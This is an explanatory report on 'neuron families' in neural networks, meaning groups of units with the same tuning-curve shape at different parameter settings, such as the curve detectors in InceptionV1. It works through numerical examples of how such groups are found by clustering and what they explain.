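# Neuron families in neural networks: grouping units by the shape of their responses, and what such groups explain

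## What is a neuron family?

A neuron family is a set of units in an artificial neural network whose responses have the same shape but differ in one parameter. In the usual example, ten units in one layer of an image classifier all respond to curved lines, each most strongly to curves at a different angle. Someone who understands one of these units and knows the angles of the other nine seems to understand all ten. This is appealing because even a modest network has thousands of units, too many to study carefully one by one. Whether studying one unit can replace studying the rest of its family depends on how alike the units are.

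### Neurons, activations and tuning curves

A neural network is a series of layers, each containing many simple components called neurons or units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the total is 4. If they are 1 and 3, the total is −2, and the function common in image classifiers turns every negative total into zero, so the activation is zero. Neurons in language models have the same structure. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the fixed function.

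Researchers first described neuron families in convolutional networks, a type of image classifier. Such a network applies one set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of numbers called a channel. According to Bau Lab's class notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, some researchers call one position in the map a neuron, but most use the word for the whole channel. In the literature on families, "neuron" also means the whole channel.

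A neuron's response profile is the list of its activations over a fixed set of inputs. Gurnee and colleagues ran their models over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of their profiles has 100 million entries.

A tuning curve is a response profile along one variable that the experimenter controls. The term comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station, since it may respond only within a certain band of some variable. Their classic example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to a cat and found that the firing rate of many neurons in its visual cortex depended on the position and orientation of the edge. A bell-shaped curve described the dependence well. Artificial neurons allow the same experiment. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in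 *Curve Detectors*, rotated images that excited one curve neuron and saw its activation trace a similar bump around one orientation. (Most of the time such a neuron does nothing. The one they studied most closely is active in about 11% of cases across the dataset.)

The inputs in a response profile can come in any order, so the profile has no visible shape until someone arranges them along a variable. Whether two neurons' responses have the same shape therefore depends on the variable chosen. For example, they might have the same shape when the inputs are arranged by angle but different shapes when they are arranged by colour.

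### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines features as directions, meaning weighted sums of the activations of neurons in a layer, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature, and every other neuron has a weight of zero.

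The general definition is useful because many neurons respond to more than one property. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. They call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible links. Later researchers have often turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as a few active features from a long list. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1.

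A circuit is a set of neurons or features, with the weights between them, that carries out a computation. One of the circuits in *Zoom In* detects cars. In this circuit, a neuron in a middle layer receives input from earlier features, and its weights make it respond more strongly to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

To find out whether a neuron matters for some output, researchers ablate it by setting its activation to zero or to its average, then see what changes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After the words "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the intact model predicts "are" with a probability that rounds to 1. With nine neurons ablated, its top prediction is "is", with a probability of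 0.65. Ablating a group of neurons in this way shows whether the group is needed for an output. To learn whether it is enough on its own, researchers use a keep-only test, in which they ablate everything else in the layer.

### The definition as a formula

Take a set of neurons and a stimulus variable s, such as the angle of a line. The set is a family if the response of each member i is roughly

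r_i(s) = a_i φ(s − s_i) + b_i

The function φ is the shape that all members share, such as a bell. Each member's response peaks at its preferred value s_i. Its gain a_i sets the height of the peak, and its baseline b_i is its response far from the peak.

For example, let φ be a bell curve with a height of 1 at its peak and about 0.61 at 20° to either side. A member with preferred angle 40°, gain 10 and baseline 1 responds with 11 to a line at 40° and with about 7 to a line at either 20° or 60°, so its activation alone cannot distinguish the last two. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same ambiguity in biological neurons and how reading several neurons at once resolves it. A second member that peaks at 70° but is otherwise identical responds with about 9.8 to the line at 60° and about 1.4 to the line at 20°.

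Neuroscientists have long used models of this kind. In the one that Kriegeskorte and Wei call canonical, every neuron has a bell-shaped curve and the preferred orientations cover the whole cycle. *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018) applies the single-neuron version to research on recommender systems and writes it as a gain times a bell plus an offset, as above. The theoretical paper *Grid-like structure is optimal for path integration* (2016) uses a stricter variant, in which N neurons have identical curves, with equal gains and baselines, and their preferred values are spaced exactly 2π/N apart around the circle.

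In the strict variant, rotating the stimulus by an angle δ makes member i give the response that the member with preferred value s_i − δ gave before. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance and write it as f(g·x) = g·f(x). For the ten curve detectors, x is the image, g is a rotation by a multiple of 36°, and f(x) is the list of ten activations. Rotating the image moves each activation to a different member without changing its value. They claim only that this holds approximately in a trained network.

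Units in a family can also differ in parameters other than angle, such as hue in some colour detectors. Colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and angle. These two parameters overlap, because shifting both hues by 180° round the colour wheel swaps the sides, which is the same as rotating the pattern by 180°. The range of angles also depends on the family. Curve detectors repeat only after 360°, line detectors after 180°, and hatch-texture detectors after 90°.

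Other cases fit the definition less well. Dog-snout detectors come in mirror-image pairs, and two settings are too few to give a curve to compare. Circle detectors exist at many sizes, with the small ones mostly in early layers and the large ones in later layers, but the glossary of *Zoom In* limits a family to a single layer. Some sets lack a member one would expect. The definition is therefore best read as a standard that groups meet to different degrees, and nobody has set a threshold below which a group stops being a family.

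### The survey that introduced the families of InceptionV1

Thinking about neurons in families also owes something to neuroscience. In the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves and about the need to pay attention to families of neurons.

In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles on what would happen if researchers went through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The network has around 10,000 neurons, a large but manageable amount of work for a group. In one of the early articles, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI surveyed the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, about a tenth of the network, and sorted them by hand into families.

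For each neuron, they examined synthetic images optimised to make it respond strongly, dataset images that excited it, the weights that compute its response from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses its output. They admitted that they studied some neurons much more closely than others. Some later received whole articles, while many got a few minutes of attention.

According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the survey, 85% of the units in the first layer fall into two categories: Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, and colour-contrast detectors. For the second layer, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020), which used the survey's labels as a starting point, lists eight categories: low frequency, Gabor, colour contrast, complex Gabor, multicolour, colour, hatch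 and uncategorized. (A complex Gabor unit responds to an edge at a given angle, largely regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is dark.) By the fifth layer there are over a dozen categories, including detectors for small heads and for circles.

These headings are looser than the formula. For the Gabor units, *Neuron-based explanations* states in advance that frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark) should vary from one member to the next. It does the same for colour contrast (the pair of colours) and complex Gabors (frequency and angle). It proposes no parameter for the other five headings in the second layer, one of which, "uncategorized", holds the leftover units. A category in the 2020 taxonomy is thus a candidate for a family in the strict sense, and confirming it requires naming the parameter and measuring the curves.

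Olah and his collaborators said much of this themselves, describing their families as ad hoc collections that humans had defined because the members seemed similar in some way. They suspected that some of the families were real, but called many others categories of convenience or categories in which they had low confidence. The main purpose was to help researchers find their way around the network and split a large problem into smaller ones. They pointed to Mendeleev's periodic table and biological taxonomies as cases where sorting came before the theory that justified it. That is a fair defence of sorting neurons, but it gives no reason to think that a theory will later justify any particular family in InceptionV1, as one did for the halogens.

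### Three meanings of "group of neurons"

Researchers group neurons for several purposes, and their terms don't distinguish between these purposes. This report covers groups of neurons that have the same response shape at different settings. Other groups consist of neurons that concern the same topic, or neurons that the network uses together in one computation. People often treat one kind of group as evidence for another.

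Grouping by topic is common in work on language models. Gurnee and colleagues sort neurons into what they call families, but define some of them by subject matter or grammatical role. Three of their "semantic" neurons respond most to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, respectively. Regions have no natural order, so even if region is treated as the parameter, there is no curve along which to compare the three responses. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each neuron the smaller cluster of languages on which its activations look different from the rest. Two neurons can both be labelled French and still respond to quite different things in French text.

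Sometimes the data for a topic group are not detailed enough to check response shape. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of how a language model handles ethical questions, used lists of neuron clusters, with an average of 575 clusters per prompt. Each cluster had a title summarizing its concept and a count of matching neurons. The lists did not include activation values for the clusters or identify their members, so a reader could not tell whether two clusters shared neurons or whether the neurons in one cluster had similar tuning curves.

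Neurons can also be grouped by whether they are used together. Shilov and colleagues look for neuron communities, groups that repeatedly influence the same predictions together, and *NeurFlow* (2025) clusters a network's core neurons by their functional relationships as a step toward drawing a circuit. Neurons that work together need not respond alike. In the car circuit, the wheel features and window features feed the same detector but respond to different objects. Conversely, two curve detectors that face opposite ways have tuning curves of the same shape, but an image patch that excites one will usually leave the other silent, so a method that looks for neurons active at the same time could easily put them in separate groups.

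### What is at stake in the definition

The worked example gives one reason to think that a family may be a better unit of explanation than a single neuron. The member that peaks at 40° responds equally to lines at 20° and 60°, so its response cannot distinguish them. The response of the member that peaks at 70° can, but it is the same for other pairs, such as 50° and 90°, which the first member separates. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) report a related finding from neuroscience, that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often insufficient for understanding how a system computes. This supports looking at more than one neuron at a time, but a family is only one of the possible larger units. He, Achterberg and colleagues list the choice of a suitable unit among the open challenges for research on large AI systems.

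The other question is how much we can claim about a family after studying a few of its members. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand to see what excites one neuron, 3b:379. Repeating that for every curve detector would have been very laborious, so he and his colleagues did it once and said that the core ideas would apply to the others. But they separately tested the claim that the curve neurons together cover all orientations, by measuring tuning curves across the family.

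Many studies stop before that step. The members that researchers examine closely are usually salient members, which stand out on the score used to find them, rather than a random sample. The score may be peak activation or attribution, an estimate of how much a neuron influenced an output. A unit with a low gain can fit the family's formula and never rank near the top. A unit can also look like a member at its peak but respond to something unrelated at lower activations, which nobody has examined.

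## How are neurons grouped by the shape of their responses?

Olah and his collaborators used their judgement to sort the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by hand. Automating this requires explicit choices about which stimuli to show, how to make the responses comparable, how to measure similarity, how to form groups and how many to form, and how to check the result. Each choice affects which families a program can find.

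Three invented neurons show how much depends on these decisions. Suppose an experimenter shows each of them a curve at eight angles and records these activations:

| Neuron | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The angles run round a circle, so 315° is next to 0°. A and B belong to one family because each has one peak with a shoulder on either side, and they differ only in where the peak lies. D has two narrow peaks on opposite sides of the circle, so it is not in the family.

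### Choosing the stimuli and recording the responses

Stimuli that vary a single property give clean tuning curves, but the experimenter must guess in advance which property to vary. Photographs avoid this guess and suit large populations better. Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues (2022), in *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*, showed mice natural images while recording from their visual cortex, because artificial patterns work well only when the experimenter fits them to each neuron's preferred position, angle and scale.

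A property that never varies in the stimuli cannot be used to tell two neurons apart. *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* (Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues, 2024) used responses to grey-scale photographs, so two cells that differed only in their preferred colour would have looked the same. Testing too narrow a range of stimuli can also make different neurons look alike. If the experimenter stops at 135°, the measurements miss D's second peak, so D's responses are (4,0,0,0) and A's are (4,2,0,0). The correlation between them rises from 0.41 over the full circle to 0.87.

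To build a profile in a convolutional network, the experimenter must reduce each neuron's map to one number per image. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) ranks images by the highest value in the map, while *NeurFlow* uses the map's average to describe image patches. The maximum and the average can rank images in opposite orders. A map with 100 positions, one at 10 and the rest at zero, has a maximum of 10 and an average of 0.1, while a map with 1 everywhere has a maximum and an average of 1. Both summaries discard the position of the response, which helps if position is irrelevant to the family and hurts if position is the family's parameter.

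### Removing gain and baseline

Two members of a family can share a shape while one responds ten times as strongly as the other. To compare the shapes alone, subtract each profile's mean and divide by the length of what remains (the square root of its summed squares). The mean of A is 1, so subtracting it gives

(3, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1)

with a length of √16 = 4. A neuron that always responds with ten times A's activation plus 5 has exactly the same normalised profile.

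A neuron that barely responds to angle can also normalise to A's shape. The profile (1.02, 1.01, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.01) does, although it varies by only 2% of the baseline. In real data, a variation that small could easily be an accident of the stimuli, and normalising enlarges it until it looks like a tuning curve. It therefore makes sense to record the strength of tuning separately. For orientation, Turishcheva and colleagues fit a sine wave to the curve and divide the wave's amplitude by the curve's mean. A researcher can then drop neurons with a low ratio, but a strict cutoff will also drop true family members with low gain, making the family look more uniform than it is.

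### Why plain correlation pairs the wrong neurons

Correlation, the usual measure of similarity, multiplies two mean-subtracted profiles entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the two lengths. For A and B:

(−3 + 1 − 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / (4 × 4) = −4/16 = −0.25

For A and D, whose mean-subtracted profile (3, −1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1) has length √24 ≈ 4.90:

(9 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 + 1 − 1) / (4 × 4.90) = 8/19.6 = 0.41

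A program that pairs the most correlated neurons would therefore pair A with D. Correlation compares two neurons' responses to the same stimulus, and A and D both respond strongly at 0°. Members of a family respond to different stimuli by definition, which lowers their correlation and makes the program less likely to pair them.

The obvious fix is to slide one profile around the circle, compute the correlation at each of the eight positions and keep the highest. Moving A two steps to the right turns it into B exactly, so the A–B score becomes 1.0. Sliding D against A gives 0.41, 0, −0.41 and 0, then the same four values again, so the A–D score stays at 0.41 and the program now pairs A with B.

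Trying eight shifts makes a high correlation by chance more likely than a single comparison does. If two neurons each responded at a single angle by accident, one at 45° and the other at 270°, their plain correlation is −0.14, but their best shifted correlation is 1.0. Coarse spacing between the tested angles causes the opposite error, because it can lower the correlation between neurons with the same response shape. If A's flanks are straight lines, an identical neuron that peaks at 22.5° has the profile (3, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and no shift in whole steps brings its correlation with A above 0.87. Shifting in a circle also makes no sense for a parameter such as size, because it would put the largest stimulus next to the smallest. For a family that varies in both hue and angle, the program must shift along both, which takes 64 comparisons per pair if each has eight values.

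Another approach is to describe each profile in a way that shifting does not affect. Any profile round a circle is a sum of waves: a constant, a wave with one cycle per turn, another with two cycles, and so on. Moving the profile changes where each wave starts but not its amplitude. Up to four cycles, which is the most that eight samples can show, the Fourier amplitudes are:

| Neuron | Constant | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
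|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.83 | 4 | 1.17 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6.83 | 4 | 1.17 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The one-cycle amplitude for A is 4 + 2cos 45° + 2cos 45° = 6.83. For D it is 4 − 4 = 0, since the two peaks fall on opposite halves of the wave and cancel. The program computes these amplitudes once per neuron and then compares the lists of amplitudes without searching over shifts.

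But amplitudes ignore the starting points of the waves, which also carry information about shape. The profiles (4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) are mirror images with identical amplitudes, although no shift turns one into the other and their best shifted correlation is only 0.66. Ignoring this difference may help someone who wants the mirror-image dog-snout detectors in one group, but otherwise it causes false matches.

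### Forming the groups and choosing how many

K-means is probably the simplest clustering method. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the profiles. It then assigns each profile to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its profiles, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. K-means always returns k groups, even when the profiles are spread evenly.

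Agglomerative clustering, the common form of hierarchical clustering, starts with each profile in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Graph-based methods link every pair of profiles whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then look for densely linked sets, for example with the Leiden algorithm.

The choice of clustering method matters most when the similarity measure is poor. For example, if a complete family has eight neurons shaped like A, one peaking at each angle, plain correlation gives neighbours a score of 0.5 and neurons two steps apart a score of −0.25. With k = 2, the best k-means solution splits the ring into two arcs of four neighbouring angles, which gives two families instead of one. A graph with a threshold of 0.45 links each neuron to its two neighbours, so the whole ring forms one connected group, with D outside it. Hierarchical clustering also recovers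 the ring if it measures the distance between groups by their closest members. But removing the neurons at 45° and 225° splits the ring into two pieces, and in a larger network, a single neuron that resembles members of two families can join them into one. A measure that ignores shifts avoids both problems in this example, because all eight neurons become identical before clustering begins.

Many researchers use the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. For each profile, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so a = 2 and b = 5 give 0.6. Researchers try several numbers of groups and keep the one with the highest average score. *NeurFlow* uses this rule to sort the image patches that excite a neuron. However, the score requires at least two groups, so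 this method can never select a single group containing all the profiles.

Researchers studying the visual cortex have mostly treated the number of groups as a provisional choice. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) sorted cells into 16 groups and defended the groups as "useful in a practical sense". Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues set the number of clusters to 50, then described the result as a continuum with around 30 dense regions. Turishcheva and colleagues, who did not know the true number, tried values from 5 to 100. The number of clusters in a paper is therefore not a reliable count of the families that exist.

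### Checking the groups on fresh stimuli

The two neurons that matched because of one accidental response each would probably not match on other stimuli. A researcher can test this by forming the groups with half the stimuli, then comparing the profiles on the other half using the shifts the program already found. Unlike a real match, an accidental one usually disappears in the second comparison. The shifts must stay fixed because searching for new ones would allow eight more chances of an accidental match.

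If two neurons have matching response profiles on photographs, testing them on new photographs rules out coincidence. But the profiles might still match because of something that usually accompanies curves in photographs, such as a particular texture. Drawings of bare curves are a stronger test because they leave out such features.

### An algorithm that ignores preferred orientation

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with cells that detect similar patterns at different angles. *Rotation-invariant clustering of neuronal responses in primary visual cortex* introduced a solution and applied it to 6,000 neurons. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues later used it on a larger scale, starting with recordings from more than 45,000 neurons in seven mice and keeping up to 2,000 neurons per mouse.

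Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues first trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response to an image. A core shared by all cells computes a set of visual features at every position. In the version that Turishcheva and colleagues describe, the core learns 16 basic patterns and applies each at eight rotations, 45° apart, giving 128 features. Each cell also has its own readout, with a mask that marks where in the image the cell responds and 128 weights for how much it uses each feature. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues call the list of weights the cell's bar code. The bar code leaves out the mask, so cells can be compared regardless of where in the image they respond.

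To match cells that differ only in orientation, we can arrange the bar code as 16 rows, one per pattern, with eight columns for the rotations, and shift all the rows together. If one cell prefers the same image as another but turned by 45°, its weights are the same except that every row is shifted by one column. Suppose cell P has a weight of 5 on pattern 1 at 0° and 3 on pattern 2 at 90°, with zeros elsewhere. Cell Q has the same weights at 45° and 135°. The distance between their bar codes is √(25 + 25 + 9 + 9) ≈ 8.2, but shifting Q's rows back by one column reduces it to zero. Cell R has both of its weights at 45°. Shifting its rows back by one column matches the first pattern but not the second, and no shift brings the distance below √18 ≈ 4.2. R should not match P, because it combines the two patterns at a different relative angle and turning the image will not make it behave like P.

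The algorithm chooses one of the eight shifts for each cell to minimize the sum of the distances between all pairs of bar codes. It then runs k-means on the aligned bar codes.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues checked the groups by simulating classical experiments on the trained network, measuring properties such as how much a larger pattern suppresses a cell's response. All 50 groups differed significantly from the whole population on at least one property, and 15 differed on every property. When the cells were grouped at random, only one group differed on any property, and none differed on every property. This is weaker support than it looks, because the simulated responses depend on the same weights that defined the groups, so cells with similar bar codes were bound to respond similarly.

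Their test on a living mouse was more independent. They recorded the same cells twice, first showing natural images to train the network and then striped patches of different sizes. The correlation between the real and predicted size-tuning curves reached about 70% of a ceiling based on how repeatable the cells' responses are. That supports the predicted curves, though it doesn't directly test the boundaries between groups. Cells within a group also vary a fair amount. The best single image for a group, moved and turned to suit each cell, drove cells to only about 60% of the activity that their individual best images produced.

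Another weakness is that two cells with the same function can have very different bar codes if the core contains redundant features, because the cells can use different weights. Turishcheva and colleagues found that they could remove between a third and a half of the core's channels without harming its predictions, which suggests a lot of redundancy. They also found that retraining the network from a different random start changed the groups. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by making clustering part of the training. The method first trains the network normally and uses k-means to find starting centres. It then alternates between updating the clusters' centres and spreads and adjusting the network, with an added penalty that pulls each cell's weights towards a cluster. The resulting groups were more consistent between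 training runs than those from a standard clustering method applied after training. Some of that consistency may come from the penalty, which favours compact groups by design.

For an artificial network, much of this machinery is unnecessary, because an experimenter can show it any image at any angle. Show each image at eight rotations and arrange a neuron's activations with one row per image and one column per rotation. Two neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles then have tables that differ by a shift of the columns, and the same alignment and clustering apply. (Turning a photograph also turns its shadows and its horizon, and it leaves blank corners to fill, so the match will be less exact than in the example of P and Q.)

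### Grouping by shared images, visual concepts or weights

Several methods group neurons by something other than their response profiles, and whether they can find families depends on what they compare. Shilov and colleagues, for instance, group neurons that jointly influence predictions across ten million prompts.

*NeuroCartography* looks for neurons in InceptionV1 that detect the same thing, in two stages. It first finds the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that excite each neuron most. It measures the overlap between two neurons' sets as the number of images in both divided by the number in either, so neurons that share 100 of their 200 images score 100/300, or 0.33. Comparing every pair would be slow, so the program uses hashing, which puts neurons with overlapping sets into the same bucket with high probability. With the settings Park and colleagues chose, two neurons with overlap s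 have a 1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰ chance of sharing a bucket. The first stage is therefore very lenient, since even two neurons with only 26 images in common have about an even chance of sharing one.

The second, stricter stage uses up to 100 images from each group to check whether the neurons respond in the same places within an image. Two neurons have an even chance of matching on a given image when their active areas overlap by about 80%, but one matching image is enough to keep them together.

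The curve detectors show how this aim differs from finding a family. Park and colleagues report that the first stage grouped them and the second separated them, because they prefer different orientations and so respond in different places. The first stage probably grouped them because one picture often contains curves at many angles. Separating them is correct if the goal is to find neurons with the same meaning, but it breaks up the best-known example of a family.

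Park and colleagues asked 244 online workers to look at image patches for six neurons and select those that belonged together. In most trials, five of the neurons came from one group and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network. Workers wrongly included the sixth neuron 11.8% of the time for the program's groups and 6.1% for groups that people had chosen by hand. When all six neurons were chosen at random, the corresponding error rate was 30.6%. People could recognise the program's groups, though less reliably than the hand-picked ones. But the workers saw only patches that strongly excite the neurons, so the experiment did not test whether the rest of their responses match.

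*NeurFlow* tries to account for polysemantic neurons. For a chosen class of image, it works backwards from the output and selects the neurons in each layer that most influence the layer above, usually 16 for each target neuron. It collects the 50 image patches that most activate each selected neuron and describes each patch by the average activation of every channel in the previous layer. Hierarchical clustering then divides a neuron's patches into "semantic groups", for example one of cat faces and another of car fronts. A second round of clustering compares these groups across neurons, and two neurons join the same group if any of their semantic groups are clustered together. A neuron that responds to cats and cars can therefore belong to both the cat group and the car group, whereas k-means would assign it to only one. However, each curve detector's patches show curves at its own preferred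 angle, and the method does not align them with the patches of other detectors.

The main experiments, on two image classifiers, removed either the selected neurons or all the others. Removing the selected neurons from one late layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. These results are better evidence that the method selects important neurons than that it groups them well. A smaller test examined particular groups. Some images that ResNet50 wrongly labelled "bee" activated groups for pink petals and green backgrounds, and when the researchers silenced those groups, the network stopped predicting "bee". This is good evidence that the groups affect the output, but it doesn't show whether their members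 have the same response shape.

Neurons can also be compared by their weights. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias respond identically to every input, so close agreement is strong evidence of a shared function. As before, though, the comparison can miss rotated versions of the same detector. A 2-by-2 detector for a horizontal edge might have weights of 1 and 1 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row, while the vertical version has 1 and −1 in both rows. Their cosine similarity, the sum of the entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the two lengths, is zero, but it rises to 1 after a quarter turn. In later layers, the inputs are themselves detectors with preferred angles, so besides turning the grid, the program must swap each input for the member of its family at the new angle. This requires having already found those families.

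A neuron's outgoing weights describe its effect on later layers but don't restrict which inputs activate it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the outgoing weights of six neurons in a language model and finds cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.73, so the neurons push the output in broadly similar directions. Their activations over 512,000 tokens are less alike. One is active on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause, another on ordinal numbers and lists. Another neuron, which the paper treats as a detector of exceptions, has a similarity of 0.84 with the average output direction of the others but is active in different contexts. Grouping by outgoing weights alone would put it with them.

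## What can a family explain that a single neuron cannot?

The best-studied family is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a group of ten neurons in the network's fifth layer. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, reports that each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, prefers different colours on the two sides of the curve, and responds slightly more when short lines run perpendicular to it. The family excludes neurons that respond to straight lines, sharp corners, or shapes made from curves, such as circles and spirals.

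In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons detect anything meaningful. Most accepted that early layers contain edge detectors, while many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between these cases, and researchers can test them carefully because curves are easy to draw.

### Seven lines of evidence

Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the ten neurons really detect curves. Most of them concern one neuron at a time:

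| Evidence | What the researchers did | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised images to excite a neuron, which reliably produced curves | One neuron |
| Dataset examples | Examined the photographs that excite a neuron most, which show curves at the expected angle | One neuron |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds | One neuron |
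| Joint tuning | Rotated images that excite one member and recorded the other members | The family |
| Implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm from the incoming weights | One neuron, or the family if the weights of several members match after rotation |
| Use | Checked that later neurons for circles, spirals and similar shapes use the curve detectors as expected | Both |
| Hand-written circuit | Set all the weights by hand and compared the result with the original | The family |

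Ten neurons could each pass the single-neuron tests without forming a family. One might respond mainly to the rims of clocks and another to the edges of leaves, and both would look like curve detectors at different angles. The joint tuning test addresses this by showing the same images to every neuron in the group. When the researchers rotated images that excited one curve detector, its activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation began to respond, and this pattern continued around the full 360°.

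The coverage is uneven, however. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36° apart, so every curve would be within 18° of some detector's preferred angle. The OpenAI team measured two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that also fill gaps.

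*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later used the same kind of test on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, to measure tuning curves for learned features. For each angle, it plotted the highest activation produced by any drawn curve at that angle. A high value shows that at least one curve at that angle excites the feature, but not how many other curves at that angle do not.

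### Distinguishing angle from strength

A second family member can distinguish two angles that activate the first equally, as in the earlier example with members that peak at 40° and 70°. Curves also vary in strength (how clear and well formed they are). Suppose neuron A's activation is s(1 + cos θ), where θ is the curve's angle and s is its strength, and neuron B has the same tuning curve shifted by 90°. For curves of strength 1 at 45° and 315°, A's activation is 1.71 for both, while B's is 1.71 for the first and 0.29 for the second.

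A curve's strength also makes A's activation ambiguous, because a weaker curve (s = 0.854) at exactly 0° produces the same activation of 1.71. B's activation again helps distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.85 for the weaker curve. Real neurons have this problem too. Olah and colleagues found that images that moderately excite a curve detector tend to show either imperfect curves or curves at the wrong angle.

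Two members still cannot distinguish some curves. A and B would both have an activation of 1.71 for a curve at 225° if its strength were 5.83. A third member, C, with its peak at 180°, removes this ambiguity. Its activation is s(1 − cos θ), so adding A and C gives 2s, whatever the angle. Once we know the strength, A gives the cosine of the angle and B gives the sine, which together determine the angle. The real curve detectors have narrower tuning curves than these, so covering the circle takes more than three members.

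Neurons that don't form a family could also distinguish the curves if their responses varied enough. The advantage of a family is that one formula describes every member, so we don't have to work out separately what each neuron contributes.

Later layers also combine several members of a family to detect a shape. A single curve detector can respond in the same way to a short arc and to part of a large circle. A complete circle excites detectors for every angle, each at a different place around the centre. Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance shows that InceptionV1 combines curve detectors in this way to detect circles, and also combines them to detect curves that face away from a centre. To explain the difference between these two shapes, we need to know where each member of the family must be active.

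### One pattern of weights instead of many

A family also makes the connections between neurons easier to describe. The curve detectors in the fifth layer receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Each connection from an early curve detector to a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both neurons respond most strongly to the same angle, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. So the later neuron responds when small curves line up along a larger one. Connections from early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

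These negative weights may correct a defect in the earlier neurons. The OpenAI team found that curve detectors in the fourth layer also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in the fifth layer do not. For example, each early detector might have an activation of 10 for its preferred curve and 2 for the opposite one. A later detector that adds the early detector for its own angle and subtracts the one for the opposite angle would then total 10 − 2 = 8 for its preferred curve and 2 − 10 = −8 for the opposite curve. The network turns the negative total into zero, so the unwanted response disappears. Studying only the early detector for the preferred angle would not reveal this, because the correction comes from another member of its family.

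The same arrangement repeats at other angles. Olah and colleagues write the rule that exactly symmetric weights would follow as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here W(a → b) is the connection from neuron a to neuron b, and T is a transformation such as a rotation by 90°. Rotating both neurons by the same amount only rotates the connection's grid of weights. Apart from that rotation, the connection depends only on the difference between the neurons' preferred angles.

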